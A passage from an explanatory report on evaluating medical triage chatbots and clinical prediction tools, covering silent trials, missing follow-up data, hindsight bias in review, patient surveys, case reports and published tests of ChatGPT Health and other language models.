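To avoid outcomes altered by treatment, an auditor could score the system only on patients who had no extra treatment, but in the example this would leave no alerts to check, because every patient with an alert was treated. Feng and colleagues point out that even where some patients go untreated, they tend to be those with low predicted risk, and the mix shifts as clinicians come to trust the system more or less. They show that an auditor can still ask the narrower question of whether untreated patients with the same predicted risk are now coming to harm more or less often than before. The answer is valid only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, or if the bias from what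 they lack stays constant over time. The more clinicians trust the system, the fewer high-risk patients they leave untreated, and the longer it can take to notice that its predictions have deteriorated.

Records from before a system was switched on also can't show how its alerts would affect care. A developer can run a model over old cases and count the alerts it would have raised, but no clinician received them. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that a real alert on Monday could change the patient's treatment, which could change the measurements that determine whether there is another alert on Tuesday.

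### Silent trials

Silent trials avoid the problem because clinicians never see the alerts, so the alerts cannot prevent the harm they predict. In a silent trial of the 1,000 patients above, an auditor would correctly find that 60 of the 100 alerts were right. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that ran silently in the NHS. Radiologists could not see its findings. The project team reviewed them afterwards and used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

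The outcome researchers use to evaluate software can depend on clinical judgement. *The silent trial* reports on software for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a build-up of urine. The researchers counted an obstruction as real if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences.

The choice of analysis also affects the results. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 visits to three Boston-area hospitals where Epic's second sepsis model had run silently. They first gave each patient a single score, as most published evaluations do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the entire stay. The AUROC was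 0.86. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. The first method produced 6 false alerts for every true one, compared with 24 for the second.

The first method selects the eight hours before sepsis began, which no clinician can identify at the time, and excludes false alerts from earlier in the patient's stay. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap between similar methods, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon. Unlike the Boston hospitals, theirs had tuned the model to local patients, so the gap probably varies from place to place.

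No analysis of a silent trial can show whether clinicians would notice an alert, believe it or have time to act on it. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly says that a silent trial can suggest, but not establish, that software saves pathologists time. Silent testing can also be impractical once a model is in use. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

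Silent trials have no formal guidelines, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found wide variation in how researchers describe and justify them. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, would like the trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

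A silent trial of a chatbot like Marta's would need another source of advice for the patient, who is waiting for an answer. A health service could run the chatbot on messages sent to its nurses, let only the nurses reply, and compare the two sets of advice. But the nurses would ask their own follow-up questions, so after the first message the chatbot would be responding to a conversation shaped by their questions instead of its own.

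### Patients whose outcomes are missing

A silent trial, like any other review, depends on finding out what happened to the patients. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people to wait before seeking care. Researchers later trace 700 of them and find that 14 came to harm, a rate of 2%. If the rate among the 300 they could not trace was 6%, another 18 people came to harm, and the true rate is 32 in 1,000, or 3.2%.

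Researchers cannot learn the 6% from the records. The 300 missing outcomes are blank whether none of those patients came to harm or all of them did, so the records are compatible with any overall rate from 1.4% to 31.4%. Reporting 2% assumes that the untraced patients fared as well as the traced ones. Some may have recovered and seen no reason to reply, while others may have gone to a different hospital or died. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age or diabetes, but this helps only if those differences explain why the risk of harm differed between traced and untraced patients. When a study compares two groups, unequal losses can also create a difference between them or hide one, a concern that arises in a Kenyan trial of guidance for clinicians.

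Linking the chatbot's transcripts to later hospital and death records would recover some of the missing outcomes. Linking them requires a reliable way to match people across systems and permission to share their data, which radiologists have named as an obstacle to monitoring. Even perfectly linked records would miss anyone who was ill at home and never sought care. A death register alone would have no entry for Marta if she spent a week in intensive care and survived.

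Active follow-up means contacting patients to ask whether they came to harm. If the researchers cannot pursue all 300 untraced patients, they can choose 60 at random and try much harder to reach them, with repeated calls and letters. Suppose they reach 50 and learn that three came to harm. That is a rate of 6%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%, and the other ten are still missing. Even so, the researchers would have some evidence about the untraced group instead of only an assumption.

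Calling Marta on Wednesday morning might help her by getting her to hospital earlier, but it would change the outcome the researchers wanted to measure. If they wait a week, they learn what the chatbot's advice led to by itself but lose the chance to help her. Researchers who call early should therefore record what the patient was planning to do and what the caller advised, so that they can report the harms they may have prevented separately from those that occurred.

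### No failures in 400 cases

A review that traces every patient and finds no harm is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of cases. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is again (1 − p)^n, where p is now the probability of failure in each case. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

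If reviewers find no failures in 400 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/400, or 0.75%. If the true rate were higher, reviewers would see no failures in a sample of this size less than 5% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a system that never fails or one that fails 7 times in every 1,000 cases. At 10,000 cases a day, a failure rate of 0.75% would mean 75 failures daily. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

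The rule assumes that the 400 cases are a random sample and that reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 1.5%. The bound also applies to the sample as a whole and may be a poor guide to the risk for the most vulnerable patients. If 20 of the 400 patients had type 1 diabetes and reviewers found no failures among them, the failure rate for people like Marta could still be as high as about 14%. A reviewer interested in rare emergencies would learn more from transcripts that mention insulin or vomiting than from additional random ones, though the resulting failure rate would apply only to conversations of that kind.

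Samples tend to be small because someone has to establish the right answer for each case. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, note that reviews of radiology AI depend on radiologists labelling scans by hand, so most cover only a small subset. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper argues for replacing sporadic manual checks with statistical tests that need fewer labelled cases. Even with such tests, finding no failures in 400 cases would not prove that a tool is safe.

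### Reviewers who know how the case ended

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias affects doctors too. In *Hindsight Bias Among Physicians Weighing the Likelihood of Diagnoses*, Arkes, Wortmann and colleagues (1981) gave physicians a case history with four possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each without further information. Others first learned which was supposedly correct, then gave the estimates they thought they would have made without knowing. Those who heard that one of the least likely diagnoses was correct rated it as far more probable than the uninformed group did.

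Knowing the outcome also changes how reviewers judge the quality of care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, took 21 real cases of injury under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or the reverse. They divided the versions between two sets and asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care, without telling them the purpose of the study. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury became temporary.

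The same bias could easily affect a review of Marta's transcript, although those anaesthetists were judging other doctors, and people may be harsher or more forgiving towards software. A reviewer who has just read "severe ketoacidosis" in her hospital notes will probably think that thirst, nausea and a glucose of 17 made the danger obvious. If she had recovered at home, the same reviewer might find the advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours reasonable. A review that starts from known harms is therefore likely to overstate how easily someone could have avoided them, and to leave equally bad advice to luckier patients uncriticised.

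The usual remedy is blinded review. Someone removes the outcome from each file and mixes in cases where the patient was not harmed, since reviewers could otherwise assume that every case went badly. Before seeing the chatbot's advice, the reviewers can also write down what they would have advised. In a second stage, they learn the outcome and consider whether different advice would have prevented it, which they cannot judge while blinded. Blinding can fail if the transcript reveals the outcome, for instance because the patient came back the next day to complain. Blinded reviewers also lack the same information that the chatbot lacked. Marta never mentioned her missed insulin, and her transcript ends before she booked the appointment and went to bed.

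## What patients do before a review takes place

Marta's outcome depends on what she does after reading the chatbot's advice. She may follow it, ask someone else, treat herself or go to sleep. Pollsters have asked people in her position what they did, and a few research teams have traced users through health records.

### Surveys of people who asked an AI

KFF (2026), a US health policy research group, surveyed 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026. In the previous year, 29% had used an AI tool or chatbot for information or advice about their physical health. Of these 407 users, 42% had not later followed up with a doctor or other health care provider, with a margin of error of six percentage points. Among people who had asked AI about mental health, 58% had not followed up with a professional.

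Many of those who did not follow up may not have needed to. For example, someone who asked what a cholesterol result means may not have needed to see a clinician. About 19% of all adults had used AI to explain a test result or diagnosis, while 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care.

In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked people whether information or advice from AI had led them to skip a medical visit in the past month that they would have made without it. The sample for this question was 2,407 of the 5,660 US adults surveyed from October 27 to December 22, 2025. Fourteen percent of recent users answered yes, according to Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*.

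Raynes and Maese project the survey's 14% to about 14 million adults, but West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) estimates that 66 million Americans have used AI for health advice, and 14% of that is about 9 million. West Health also reports that 84% of recent users in the same survey "still saw a healthcare provider". This appears to be just the share who answered no, and people can truthfully answer no if they never planned to see anyone.

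To answer the question, respondents also had to judge what they would have done without the AI, which they could not observe. Of the recent users, 27% had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% partly because they couldn't afford one. Some of them might not have seen a doctor even without the AI. The survey could not include anyone who had died or was too ill to respond, and nobody checked whether those who skipped a visit had needed one.

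AI advice can also prompt people to seek care. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 403 people in Saudi Arabia who had used generative AI for health questions. About 22% had postponed a visit after reassurance from the AI, while 25% had sought care on its advice. The researchers recruited through social media, and 18% of respondents worked in healthcare, so the percentages may not apply to the wider public.

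### Tracing what users of online triage did

Researchers have long known more about the advice that symptom checkers give than about what users do with it. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* describes an earlier study of 158,000 consultations with the symptom checker Buoy. After seeing its advice, 32% of users said they would seek less urgent care than they had planned, and 4% said more urgent care. The study did not establish whether the advice was safe or whether users did as they said. In 2022, *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* found little evidence on whether people follow triage advice, and no data on the consequences of symptom checkers' errors.

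Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, went further and checked what people did. They enrolled 1,470 adults who used Ada Health's symptom checker through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network. Before and after the assessment, participants said what care they planned to seek. The team then searched CUF's records for any visit in the next 14 days and emailed everyone who had none.

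Of the 721 people whose actions were known, 659 had also stated a plan after the assessment. Only 45% of those 659 used the level of care they had planned, while 32% chose something less urgent and 19% something more urgent. A reviewer who inferred what patients did from the advice and their stated plans would therefore often have been wrong.

Among patients whose non-emergency visits a panel of doctors could assess, 30% had planned an appropriate level of care beforehand and 64% ended up using one. The study had no control group, so the app may not have caused all of this large increase. Some patients might have changed their minds as their symptoms changed. The app also offered links for booking video calls and appointments, and Cotte and colleagues could not separate the effect of these links from that of the advice.

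The panel could not rate the 50 people who stayed at home, because they had no clinical notes. The team did not know what had happened to another 749 participants, so the study is subject to the bias from missing outcomes that affects any record review. These participants had more often chosen to manage their symptoms at home or see a specialist. To join, participants also had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which favoured people who already intended to seek care.

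Some users look for different advice before they leave the app. In *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App*, Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues (2025) analysed the sessions of 62,006 people using a Brazilian hospital's app. Users answer questions about one complaint, such as headache or abdominal pain, and the app then either places them in a queue for a video consultation or recommends an emergency department. About 63% of users went through more than one set of questions in a session, and 28% went through four or more. Those whose first recommendation was an emergency department were more likely to start again. They may have chosen the wrong complaint the first time or wanted an answer that let them stay at home. The app's logs do not show where they went afterwards.

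People disregard human triage too. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls to England's urgent-care phone line with emergency department records and found that 11% of patients went to an emergency department after being advised to look after themselves or see a primary care service. Ignoring advice in this way can protect patients from under-triage. If Marta had distrusted the chatbot and gone to hospital on Tuesday night, its error would have done her little harm.

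### Case reports of delay and self-treatment

Published cases show how a delay can happen. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who had episodes of double vision after a heart procedure. The doctor who performed it called them harmless after-effects and advised him to contact a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they returned. When they did, he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. It said yes, told him to inform his doctor and added that such problems usually pass.

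He stayed at home for about 24 hours, until a third episode made him call an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no remaining symptoms.

The paper's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT, but the details allow more than one explanation. A doctor had already reassured the man. He also suspected a stroke and hoped ChatGPT would offer a milder explanation that would save him a trip to hospital. When Saenger and colleagues asked the chatbot directly whether the symptoms could mean a stroke, it warned against delaying medical care. The man's wish for reassurance may have influenced both his question and how he read the answer.

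Other patients have treated themselves. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a 60-year-old man took sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT about eating less salt, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. Vice describes a Moroccan man who asked ChatGPT about a growth near his anus. The chatbot mentioned haemorrhoids and a procedure that cuts off their blood supply with a rubber band, so he tried it himself with thread. The growth was a genital wart, and he arrived at hospital in agony. A correction could have helped the first man at any time while he was taking bromide, but the second man needed one before he used the thread.

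MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* covers a lawsuit by a Florida pastor who alleges that he relied on ChatGPT, delayed seeking care and suffered a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations. A legal complaint presents one side's account, so it is weaker evidence than a clinical case report.

Chatbots have also shortened the delay in some cases. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a man in his early sixties who had chest discomfort, a cold sweat and pain in his lower teeth. He blamed dental trouble or tiredness, and his pulse and blood pressure did not alarm him. He typed his symptoms into a commercial AI system, whose response prompted him to seek emergency care for what turned out to be a heart attack.

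Doctors tend to write up striking cases, and they can only write up patients who reach them. Reports like these show that a sequence of events can happen, but not how often it happens or what the same patient would have done without a chatbot.

### People who lose nothing by waiting

Many people who put off a visit recover without harm from the delay. PBS describes one user who consults AI about minor ailments before taking time off to see a doctor, which seems sensible. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 19 percent of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, though this was their own judgement.

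In a study by Cotte and colleagues, 37 of 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department chose a different level of care. Doctors could assess 29 of the 37 from a later consultation, and judged that 27 had not needed emergency care. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture. The symptom checker had correctly told both to seek emergency care, but they went elsewhere.

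The team also checked for later problems among all 207 people who had used less urgent care than they first planned. Five (2.4%) needed an emergency department three to eleven days later. That is reassuring, but CUF's records miss many admissions to public hospitals. The app also told people not to use it in an emergency, so patients like Marta should have been rare in the study.

The objection is a strong argument against checking everyone in the same way. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people to wait, and ten of them come to serious harm as a result. A nurse who phones all 1,000 will make 990 calls that prevent no serious harm, and may send some healthy people to hospital. But the other ten are no better off because 990 people recovered. Their chances depend on how much harm waiting does before someone checks the advice they were given.

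### Time, information and contact

Lost clinical time matters most in illnesses that progress quickly. In a stroke, brain tissue dies while a vessel is blocked. Doctors normally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, although brain scans let them treat some patients later. The Swiss patient waited at home for more than five times that long. His symptoms resolved, but a patient with a lasting blockage could have missed the treatment. Marta's illness allows more time for treatment, but fluids and insulin on Tuesday night could still prevent her severe acidosis on Wednesday.

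Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026), in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, studied people who hung up before reaching an adviser. They compared 19,056 of these calls in Bradford with 168,609 calls that reached triage. Among callers who went to an emergency department with a problem that needed its facilities, those who had hung up arrived a median of 10 hours after the call, compared with 8 hours for the others. Callers who hung up were also much less likely to go to an emergency department in the first 72 hours.

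A two-hour delay takes up almost half of the usual treatment window for stroke. The study does not show that hanging up caused the delay, since people with milder symptoms may be more likely to give up waiting. Pilbery and colleagues also could not tell whether the people who arrived later did worse in the long run. The evidence that delay is dangerous in illnesses such as stroke is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much harm digital advice causes by delaying people.

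Review can take longer to begin when patients use AI outside business hours. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 42% of recent users had turned to AI partly because they wanted help outside those hours. A review team that starts at nine in the morning would find many of their conversations already several hours old. Even reaching the patient with a warning may not be enough. Price and Von Raesfeld (2026) argue in *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors* that a warning only prolongs the patient's uncertainty if no clinician is available to respond.

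Information disappears as symptoms change and memories fade. By Wednesday night, Marta may be too drowsy to mention the two missed doses of insulin. When a neurologist examined the Swiss patient, only slight problems with his left hand remained, and these cleared within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit. His chat log survived, so Saenger and colleagues could see exactly what he had asked and test a different wording. Without the log, they would have had only his recollection that the chatbot's answer was "valuable, precise and understandable".

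Clinicians may never learn that a patient used a chatbot. In the Saudi survey, 66% of users had not told their clinician. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, found that some people hid the source of their information because they expected clinicians to dismiss it. Xie and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers have the platform, model, time stamp and data sources behind the advice. Reviewers need these details because a developer may update the model before anyone tries to reproduce its answer. For an app like the Brazilian one, they would also need a record of every attempt, since the last set of answers may differ from the first.

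A service can lose contact with a patient even when it has their details. Cotte and colleagues emailed participants with no recorded visit between 14 and 28 days after the assessment, but learned what only about one in five of them had done. Pilbery and colleagues could not match about 20% of the abandoned calls to a patient. A public chatbot may have no phone number or emergency contact for its users.

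Patients can also stop trusting the service. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Someone who has had such advice may ignore the next message from the same company, even if a nurse wrote it. Distrust of clinicians has a similar effect, and 21% had turned to AI partly because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored.

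### An illustrative model of harm prevented

A simple model shows how these losses combine. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any study.

Share of harm prevented = share of cases reviewed × share of errors caught × share of patients reached inside the window × share who act on the correction

Suppose reviewers read 5% of conversations and catch 80% of the dangerous errors in them. They reach 30% of the affected patients in time, and 70% of those act on the correction. The review then protects 84 of every 10,000 patients who would otherwise come to harm (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.0084). If a clinician checks every case before release, every conversation is read and every correction arrives in time. With the other two rates unchanged, this protects 56%, or 5,600 of the 10,000.

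| Arrangement | Reviewed | Caught | Reached in time | Act on it | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% sample, reviewed later | 5% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 0.84% |
| 5% sample, checked before release | 5% | 80% | 100% | 70% | 2.8% |
| Every case, reviewed later | 100% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 16.8% |
| Every case, checked before release | 100% | 80% | 100% | 70% | 56% |

In this example, faster review of the same small sample helps much less than slow review of every case. A service that cannot check everything could choose its sample by risk. If the 5% of conversations that mention insulin, chest pain or sudden weakness contain 40% of the dangerous errors, the first share in the formula should be 40%, and even a late review would prevent 6.7% of the harm.

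The 70% is also uncertain. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* cites a sample of nearly 500 people in which three in four followed a symptom checker's recommendations, but patients may respond differently to a nurse who phones to say that the earlier advice was wrong. Cost and work can also stop patients from following advice. One Reddit user was reluctant to follow ChatGPT's advice to go to an emergency room because of possible complications with workers' compensation.

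The model multiplies the four shares as if they were independent, which they may not be. Suppose half of the dangerous errors involve illnesses that progress quickly, and reviewers catch all of these errors but reach none of the patients in time. For the slower illnesses, they catch 60% of the errors and reach 60% of those patients in time. On average, reviewers still catch 80% of the errors and reach 30% of the patients in time, but they do both in 18% of cases, not the 24% found by multiplying the averages. This lowers the overall result from 0.84% to 0.63%.

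The model also weights every harm equally and assumes that a correction prevents either all of a harm or none of it, although a late call might still spare Marta some of the damage. It leaves out the cost of review, the delay from waiting for approval, and the harm reviewers do when they change correct advice. It also doesn't account for patients who protect themselves by seeking care when they get worse.

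The formula's largest omission may be the benefit to later patients. It assigns no value to a late review of Marta's transcript, even if that review leads the developer to make the chatbot ask people with type 1 diabetes about missed insulin.

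## Tests with written cases and simulated patients, with and without clinical context

Written cases avoid several problems of record review. Because researchers invent the patient and doctors agree in advance on the right advice, nobody is lost to follow-up and no treatment can hide a mistake. Researchers can also run the test before anyone uses the system, so the results can protect even the first real patient. But an invented patient does not forget to mention missed insulin, misread the answer or go to bed unless the researchers build that into the test.

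### The test of ChatGPT Health

The figures for ketoacidosis advice like Marta's come from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. A team at Mount Sinai in New York ran the test from January 9 to 11, 2026, starting two days after OpenAI launched the product, and Nature Medicine published it in February. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

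ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case. Three physicians set the correct level from published guidelines and agreed closely with each other. They chose a single level for half of the cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table covers the cases with a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
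|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% figure drew the most attention. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes it as more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. The figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered only two conditions, worsening asthma and early ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In all 33, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

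The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly high, which can mean that breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health sometimes mentioned this warning sign in its explanations but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis errors, it named the condition correctly but still recommended waiting.

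The researchers think the system recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is likely to progress. They later tested it on stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and it recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. They ran these cases on January 27, so OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

Sixteen variations of one case provide much less information than 16 different cases. If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate would run from about 39% to 64%, but they are not, so the real uncertainty is greater. Adding the four textbook emergencies would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither rate estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency in ordinary use, because the cases were not chosen to match the emergencies that users describe.

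The effect of playing down the symptoms is also easy to overstate. The reported odds ratio of 11.7 applies only to the borderline cases and measures any change from the system's usual advice, in either direction. The advice changed in 8 of 240 responses without a remark playing down the symptoms and in 32 of 240 with one. Those counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, calculated as (32/208) ÷ (8/232). The 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.7 to 36.6.

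Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care. The remark made the advice less stable, but there is little evidence that it made the advice less urgent. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13%) than without it (18%), but the difference could be due to chance.

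ChatGPT Health also has an automatic check that can work in time. When a user may be suicidal, a banner linking to a US crisis line is supposed to appear below the answer. The researchers tested seven such scenarios, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared at least once in 4 of the 14 cases. For one patient who had thought about a method, it appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results added, although those results had no bearing on the patient's risk of suicide.

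These systems' stated confidence is a poor guide to their errors, which makes it a poor way to choose which answers a clinician should review. The Mount Sinai team found no clear sign that ChatGPT Health was more confident when it was right, after accounting for differences between cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses that under-triaged an emergency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, so a clinician who reviewed only low-confidence answers would have missed them all.

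### Objections to the answer format

Nature Medicine published the peer reviewers' comments with the researchers' replies. One reviewer pointed out that real users write long, unstructured messages, unlike the tidy summaries in the test. The researchers replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effects of race, gender and the other conditions. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real messages leave out more information. The reviewer also thought that people in an emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance. The researchers answered that the product is available at all hours and does not turn emergencies away, and that OpenAI's own health benchmark includes emergency referral.

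Another reviewer objected to making ChatGPT Health choose a letter. The prompt told it to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question. The reviewer suggested letting it answer freely and classifying the answers afterwards. The researchers kept the letters because they are easy to score consistently, but acknowledged that open conversation might produce more hedged advice. They had not tried any other wording. OpenAI objected more broadly, telling Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

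Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about format. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they ran the original 60 cases, without the added conditions, through six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each case with the same facts in words a patient might use, and had a doctor check the rewrites.

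| Patient's message | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, as in the original test | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style wording | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but the rate of missed emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. Without the added conditions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four emergency cases. That result is the right comparison for these rates, not its 52%, which includes all 16 conditions.

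Two language models scored the free-text answers by matching each one to a letter on the scale. Every answer to an emergency case that they scored as too low was matched to "within 24–48 hours". For the ketoacidosis case with symptoms only, the tested models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones at once, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not take them. The scoring models counted only the main recommendation, and the scale has no level for same-day care, so they scored this answer as if it allowed her to wait up to two days.

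Marta would have been much better off with that answer than with the one she received, but her safety would still have depended on what happened in the next hour. With ketone strips, she might have been on her way to hospital by half past eight, but without them she might still have gone to bed if she overlooked the last part of the advice. In 60% of the free-text answers, the need for more urgent care depended on information the model did not yet have, but the test ends before the patient replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests to include scripted replies to the model's questions so that it can revise its advice.

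The retest supports the objection that a single letter is a poor measure of advice, but it does not show that the advice is safe. The models wrote new answers for each format, so some of the extra under-triage may reflect worse advice and not just harsher scoring. Results were poor in all four formats for the asthma case that gave only symptoms. A doctor on the team did not think that patient necessarily had to go straight to the emergency department, so some of the disagreement is about what the correct medical advice was.

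Format can also affect results in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used an asthma case of their own. Three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they answered freely. The team initially concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but withdrew that general claim after the second experiment. It is also unclear whether the original error rates were a lower bound, because patient-style wording improved accuracy when models chose a letter and reduced it when they answered freely.

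Another approach uses software that produces only fixed categories. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage level. The best model got 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases right, but agreed with an existing triage algorithm in only 56.1% of 10,000 real cases. The second figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the algorithm may have been wrong in some cases. The models did better at recognising emergencies early. With a 5% error margin, the best could classify about half of users as emergency or non-emergency, leaving the rest to complete the full assessment.

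### When members of the public ask the questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested LLMs with real people instead of tidy written messages. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, often an internet search. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and imagined being that patient at home. Participants then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

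The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran the experiment again with a language model playing the participant.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a person | 66% to 73% | – |
| Person who had used the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
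| Simulated person who had used the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model users.

Communication between users and the model failed in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Marta made this kind of omission when she didn't mention her insulin. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be stress, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

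The models' advice could also vary greatly with small changes in wording. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One response advised lying down in a dark room, while the other correctly recommended emergency care.

Even when a model suggested the right condition, the participant often did not choose it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Participants' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A reviewer who saw the correct diagnosis in such a transcript might assume that the patient had understood it.

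The participants were not ill, so they had less reason than a frightened patient to read carefully or keep asking questions. The models are more than two years old, and current ones are much more accurate. Newer models may also produce better questions. In the retest of the ChatGPT Health cases, 37% of free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient. Finding out how far this closes the gap would take another study with real people.

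Simulated people were a poor substitute for the human participants. They did better, and for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right level of care either every time or never. How well they named conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. A language model playing a patient is usually articulate and attentive, so a test that relies on one may miss the misunderstandings that matter most.

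### Three layers of clinical context

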